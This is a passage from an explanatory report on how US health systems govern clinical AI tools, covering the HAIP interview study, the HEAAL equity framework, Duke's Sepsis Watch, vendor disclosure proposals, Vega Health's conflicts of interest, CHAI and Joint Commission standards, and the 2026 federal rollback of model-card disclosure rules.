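Kim and colleagues argue that health systems need shared standards for this work. They start with vendors, who save time and money if their products don't need regulatory approval and so have an interest in presenting them that way. The interviews offer some support for this, since the expert on regulation said that people often asked how to "fall on that side of things." The incentive isn't limited to vendors. Duke also made sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support.

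If no regulator checks a product, the buyer must check it. Interviewees described this burden directly, and the researchers inferred that regulatory uncertainty causes it. Approval would remove only part of the burden, because regulators often authorize devices without evidence that they improve care.

Buyers of the same product then repeat one another's work. Interviewees had seen duplicated assessments inside their own organizations, and the paper extends the point to the whole market. This is plausible, but some repetition is necessary, as the different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory show. With shared standards, hospitals could avoid each having to decide what to test, but they would still need to run the tests locally.

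According to the same argument, poorer health systems fall further behind because they can't afford the checks. Interviewees did mention unequal resources, but few worked at poor hospitals, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The white paper warns of the same "AI divide."

Kim and colleagues also predict that richer health systems will turn away from vendors and build their own tools. The examples in Becker's Hospital Review are mixed. City of Hope replaced a commercial documentation tool with its own, but MUSC Health chose Epic's product over a small vendor's.

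On learning, the last step, Kim and colleagues say that uncertainty about best practice, which comes partly from gaps in regulation, makes health systems reluctant to tell others how they use and govern AI. They present this as a finding, but none of the interview quotations they print describes an organization holding back information. Joyce and colleagues give the claim some support by asking policymakers to consider legal protections for organizations that share information about AI safety.

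The interviews provide direct evidence that health systems wanted shared standards, but not that such standards would make care safer.

### When governance is only for show

Internal governance can also fail by becoming a show of compliance. Kim and colleagues cite a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how organizations responded to civil rights law. Edelman was concerned with "symbolic structures," such as offices and policies that make an organization look compliant but do little to achieve what the law intended. In a hospital, these might be a committee that approves every tool or a list of AI products that nobody updates.

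Interviewees saw vendors' access to health system leaders as an added danger. In response, the paper recommends giving responsibility to people with enough independence, expertise and capacity to carry it out, but it offers no test of whether a committee meets that standard. One useful sign would be whether the committee ever stops a tool.

Kim and colleagues conclude that governance must work at the "organizational, not algorithmic, level." An accurate model does little good if new nurses don't know about it or nobody has arranged the care that should follow an alert. CLIA certification applies a similar principle to laboratories. But "not algorithmic" goes too far, since Duke's team found the fault in its pediatric sepsis model only by examining the model itself.

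## Guides, policy proposals and shared standards since 2023

In May 2023, a month before the study appeared, HAIP released free guides for health system leaders based on what it had learned. The guides cover the process from finding a problem to retiring a product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health AI Partnership Publishes Best-Practice Guides* (2023), and HAIP invited other organizations to add guides and case studies. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), which was a HAIP partner, each guide explains why a question matters and then gives steps for answering it. The first decision point, for example, has separate guides on finding problems across the organization, ranking them, and judging whether a given technical approach suits them. Sendak said that many of the country's 7,000 hospitals could not keep up with changes in the technology and its regulation.

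By 2025 there were 31 guides. *Aligning AI principles and healthcare delivery organization best practices* (Hasan, Prizant and colleagues, 2025) compared them with published principles for AI. Principles tend to state aims, such as fairness, while the guides describe what staff should do. Several HAIP leaders, including Sendak, co-wrote the comparison. A close match would show that the guides cover the accepted topics, but not that hospitals using them choose better tools.

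### Checking effects on health equity

The interviews had produced no agreement on how to tell whether a new tool would worsen health inequities, so HAIP held a workshop on that question on February 15, 2023. According to Sendak and colleagues, participants could share what they learned but not who had said it, and the organizers excluded regulators, journalists and AI vendors so that people could speak openly. The 77 participants came from all ten healthcare organizations then in HAIP and from its partners. NewYork-Presbyterian presented its model for predicting postpartum depression, and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation (PCCI) presented one that sorts patients into groups to help plan services.

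The result was a framework called Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), which Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, set out in full. It covers five areas:

- **Accountability:** who is responsible for the tool, and what they will do if it causes harm.
- **Fairness:** whether the tool and the work around it treat groups of patients impartially.
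- **Fitness for purpose:** whether the tool suits the problem, and whether a simpler rule would do.
- **Reliability and validity:** whether it gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to measure.
- **Transparency:** whether users and patients learn how it works and what could go wrong.

The developers dropped a sixth area, policy and regulation, because no single set of steps could cover every use and every state's rules.

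A health system follows 37 procedures for an existing tool or 34 for a new one, arranged by the eight decision points. Staff first search the literature for known inequities and check whether their own records show them. They then set an equity objective, which may be as modest as not widening a gap, and choose matching fairness measures. In later steps, they test the tool on past and live data, involve patients from disadvantaged groups in the design, and track whether the gap is changing. If the gap isn't moving toward the objective, the health system updates the tool or retires it.

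HEAAL treats the fairness of a model and its effect on health equity as separate questions. In one published case, a model predicted which patients would miss appointments, and the plan was to double-book them. An assessment found that the plan would worsen inequities. Making the predictions equally accurate for every group would not have solved the problem, because the harm came from the double-booking.

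Conversely, a model that looks unfair may help. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients in each of two groups for possible kidney disease, and 80 in each group have it. Doctors have already diagnosed 90% of the sick patients in group A, but only half of those in group B.

| Group | Flagged | Have the disease | Already diagnosed | Share that looks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 72 | 72% |
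| B | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40% |

The tool is right 80% of the time in both groups, but the hospital's records make it look much worse for group B. If the hospital rejected it as unfair, it would miss the chance to find 40 undiagnosed people in group B and eight in group A. Someone would have to test the flagged patients who had no diagnosis to find this out. Comparing results by group, which interviewees had recommended as a basic check, can therefore mislead when some groups have had worse access to diagnosis.

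Duke staff tested HEAAL twice on a model that predicts sepsis in children. In the first round, data scientists repeated similar analyses under different headings and asked for the procedures to be arranged in the order of the eight decision points. They also wanted to know whose approval each step needed. In the second round, a project manager and two data scientists found the new order easier to follow. The project manager said the work took substantial effort but was manageable.

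The paper calls the framework "valid, thorough, and user-friendly," but these tests support only "user-friendly," and only for Duke. They show that a well-staffed team could follow the steps, but they don't show that following them reduces inequity. All three case studies also involved tools that organizations had built themselves, while most hospitals buy theirs.

Kim and colleagues write that a hospital has to repeat the HEAAL assessment even if another hospital has already assessed the same tool, because the answer may differ. They expect that health systems will need outside support to complete the full process for every tool, and that some will avoid AI altogether if nobody pays for the checks. Among other things, they suggest paying more for products that have passed a rigorous assessment. They also worry that HEAAL could become a "rubber stamp," with hospitals choosing the patients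 or results that look best. To prevent this, they propose public registries like those for clinical trials, where a hospital would record its plan before reporting results.

### One tool mapped in full

Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the history of Sepsis Watch in *The algorithm journey map*. They conducted 20 interviews with the engineers and scientists who had led the project, and drew diagrams showing who did what at each stage and what the team would do differently.

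Some early technical choices in Sepsis Watch caused trouble years later. The team assumed nobody would use the tool in intensive care and cut off each patient's data at the point of transfer there. When users later asked to extend it to the general wards, the team had to start a new version. The team's first model also needed too much computation to run in live use, a problem discovered only when the team began connecting it to the hospital's systems. The team spent six months finding out that Epic's platform couldn't run the model.

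The organizational problems were at least as large. The rapid-response nurses who would use Sepsis Watch belonged to the cardiology service, which wasn't mainly responsible for sepsis care, so Duke moved them into a new program led by the physician who had championed the project. The team thought the busy nurses would not have made time for the tool without the move.

The team had also consulted physician leaders throughout but not the nurse leaders who would have to supply staff for the launch. It learned of the omission at a meeting with the chief nursing officer shortly before the rollout, and had to hold more meetings and change the workflow. A few months after launch, the team discovered that another group of nurses, who had received tablets for the tool, were too busy to use them.

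These details explain much of what the 2023 interviewees said about involving users early. But they come mainly from the people who built the tool. Such a map can leave out people with less power, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, and nurses might have described the same events differently.

Boag and colleagues concluded that the effort needed to make the map was "not scalable." They advised against making one for every tool but still recommended a Model Facts label for each. They also did not want anyone to copy Duke's route, which they described as circuitous and confusing, and called for a standard process that health systems could share.

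### The proposals to the Senate

In February 2024, Sendak told the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare, that it could add HAIP's safeguards to the conditions hospitals must already meet to take part in the program. Unlike a free guide, such a requirement would reach nearly every hospital.

He added that safeguards alone would help only the few organizations already moving quickly with AI. Most others needed an "onramp" first, and he asked for investment in three kinds of support. Regional hubs would give smaller sites technical help. New infrastructure, separate from the record systems, would let hospitals test several products at once and keep monitoring them. Training would prepare clinical, technical and operational leaders to govern AI locally.

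Sendak's precedent for AI centers was the federal program that spread electronic health records about 15 years earlier. It helped pay for the software and funded 62 regional extension centers to help providers with few resources install it. The program did spread the technology, as Sendak said, but installing a record system is largely a one-time project. Clinical AI needs checking for as long as a hospital uses it, so centers for AI would need ongoing funding.

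The order of the two proposals matters. If Medicare imposed the safeguards before the support existed, poor hospitals might have to give up useful tools or produce paperwork that nobody acted on. But hospitals may still be using tools they can't check, and waiting until every hospital has a data scientist would leave their patients unprotected.

The efforts that followed were mostly voluntary or private. HAIP helps rural clinics and other organizations with AI, and the Joint Commission launched an optional certification in 2026. Sendak also started a company to do some of the work he had asked the government to fund.

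### What vendors should tell buyers

HAIP's next product dealt with the missing vendor information that interviewees had complained about. Its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework, described in the journal NEJM AI in 2026, lists what health systems should request and vendors should disclose. Healthcare Innovation summarizes its five domains:

1. What the system does, how people should use it, and whom it affects.
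2. How well it performs, its possible biases and risks, and its regulatory status.
3. How the vendor protects and checks data, how long it keeps them, and what else it may do with them.
4. What the system needs in order to work with the hospital's own systems, how long that takes, and what it costs in total.
5. What the vendor will do after launch to support, monitor and maintain it.

The Model Facts label covers only part of this. Sendak wrote that labels are useful for frontline clinicians who need a short summary, but that people deciding whether to buy and install a product need more detail on more subjects. For example, a purchasing committee needs to know whether the vendor may reuse patient data and who will repair the model when a laboratory changes its codes, but a nurse answering an alert doesn't.

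The framework can standardize the questions, but vendors may still not answer them or may give unreliable answers. The accuracy figures Epic published for its first sepsis model gave buyers little warning of its weaknesses. Testing a model on local patients would still be a more reliable check.

Sendak now has a commercial interest in how hospitals buy AI. He founded Vega Health in 2025 and raised $4 million from Bessemer Venture Partners that October, according to Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025). Vega's marketplace opened with about a dozen models from Duke, including Sepsis Watch. In June 2026 it added five from PCCI, another HAIP member, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation*.

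Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth* reports that Vega connects to a hospital's data and tests models on its patients, so that the hospital can compare them before buying. If the hospital buys one, Vega shares revenue with the model's owner. It then monitors the model's accuracy, use by staff and patient outcomes, and advises the hospital whether to keep paying.

This could help a hospital that has nobody to run such tests. But the company judging whether a tool works also earns money when the hospital buys it. Sendak describes the service as objective and transparent, and a marketplace with many models has less reason to defend any one of them. Vega would still lose income if it told a customer to stop using a tool and not replace it. A hospital would be safer if somebody without a stake in the sale reviewed the results.

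Sendak has also changed his view of what hospitals can do. In 2021 he said that health systems could and must learn to judge AI for themselves. In 2025 he told Axios that it was "impossible that every organization" could do this alone. The interviews and HEAAL's heavy demands on staff both support the later view. That view also implies a market for Vega.

The company was founded partly because Sepsis Watch had not spread widely. After about ten years of work and a multimillion-dollar federal grant to commercialize it, only two health systems had deployed it. Sendak blames the lack of a sales channel like that of record-system companies, which can turn on a new product for their existing customers. Epic's original sepsis model spread widely despite its poor performance. Access to customers has mattered more than evidence in this market, and better disclosure would change that only if buyers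 acted on it.

Sendak remains on HAIP's leadership council. In 2024, Sendak and colleagues listed 21 groups working on AI in healthcare and marked only HAIP as having no industry participation. That is no longer accurate, because HAIP's leaders include the head of an AI company.

### National guidance and certification

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the largest effort to set common standards. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

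Much of the guidance resembles what HAIP's interviewees had asked for. Under it, hospitals should name someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI and keep the board informed. Before buying a tool, they should ask the vendor how it was tested and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample representative of the hospital's setting. After launch, they should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and use existing safety committees where possible. They should also report AI-related problems confidentially to an independent body so that other hospitals can learn from them. Confidential reporting would address the reluctance to share experience that the 2023 study described.

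The guidance calls itself "an initial, high-level document." Its monitoring section tells hospitals to validate tools regularly but sets no minimum accuracy or timetable. A hospital that reviewed a sepsis alert every month and one that reviewed it every year could both say they were following the advice.

CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks on May 27, 2026, with baseline controls, examples and tools. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups, and more than 100 healthcare organizations contributed, including community health centers. The playbooks cover eight elements, adding the management of outside suppliers and the resources an organization needs. An official who supports health centers in South Carolina called them a useful reference that took account of those centers' limited capacity. Her comment appeared in CHAI's own announcement, so it is weak evidence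 that small providers can follow the playbooks.

The Joint Commission launched its certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it is voluntary and covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, training and efforts to reduce risk and bias. It does not certify AI products. The CLIA certificate also applies to an organization rather than a product, but laboratories need one to be paid by Medicare. The Joint Commission eventually made antibiotic stewardship a condition of accreditation, but for AI it has started with voluntary certification.

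Shared standards now exist for how a hospital should organize its oversight. There is less agreement on what counts as an adequate test of a particular tool, the part that takes the most expertise. Many groups have also published guidance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that advises the government, provides questions for vendors and sample contract terms in its *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026). CHAI has a standard form for describing a product, the *Applied Model Card*, and a public registry of completed forms. A systematic review, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, adds a scale for rating how far an organization's governance has developed.

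Some variety is useful while nobody knows which approach works best. But a vendor may now have to answer several overlapping questionnaires, and a small hospital has to choose among standards that were meant to reduce its work.

### Federal rules in late 2026

While voluntary standards multiplied, the federal government cut back its own requirements. Its main requirement for predictive tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the record software that hospitals use to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how the developer had validated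 it, and its known risks. In his Senate testimony, Sendak said that Duke's Model Facts labels had laid the groundwork for this rule.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a rule known as HTI-5 that removes the requirement. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the section on these disclosures, which it called AI model cards. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule is much less sweeping, dropping 14 criteria and revising seven. It still removes the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in savings is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the AI disclosures cost vendors.

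ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, which is December 27. The disclosure requirement was therefore still in effect in early December, and it will have lasted about two years when it ends later that month.

The FDA dropped its time-critical factor in January, and a vendor selling a sepsis alert may soon face neither FDA review nor an ONC requirement to explain how the model works.

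The rule gave every user of certified software the same 31 facts without having to bargain for them. Losing them matters less if few hospitals read them, and Sendak argues for the disclosure framework on the grounds that a summary of a model isn't enough to base a purchase on. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the information and write the answers into a contract. A large health system can walk away from a vendor that refuses, but a small hospital that depends on its record-system vendor for all its technical help is much less able to.
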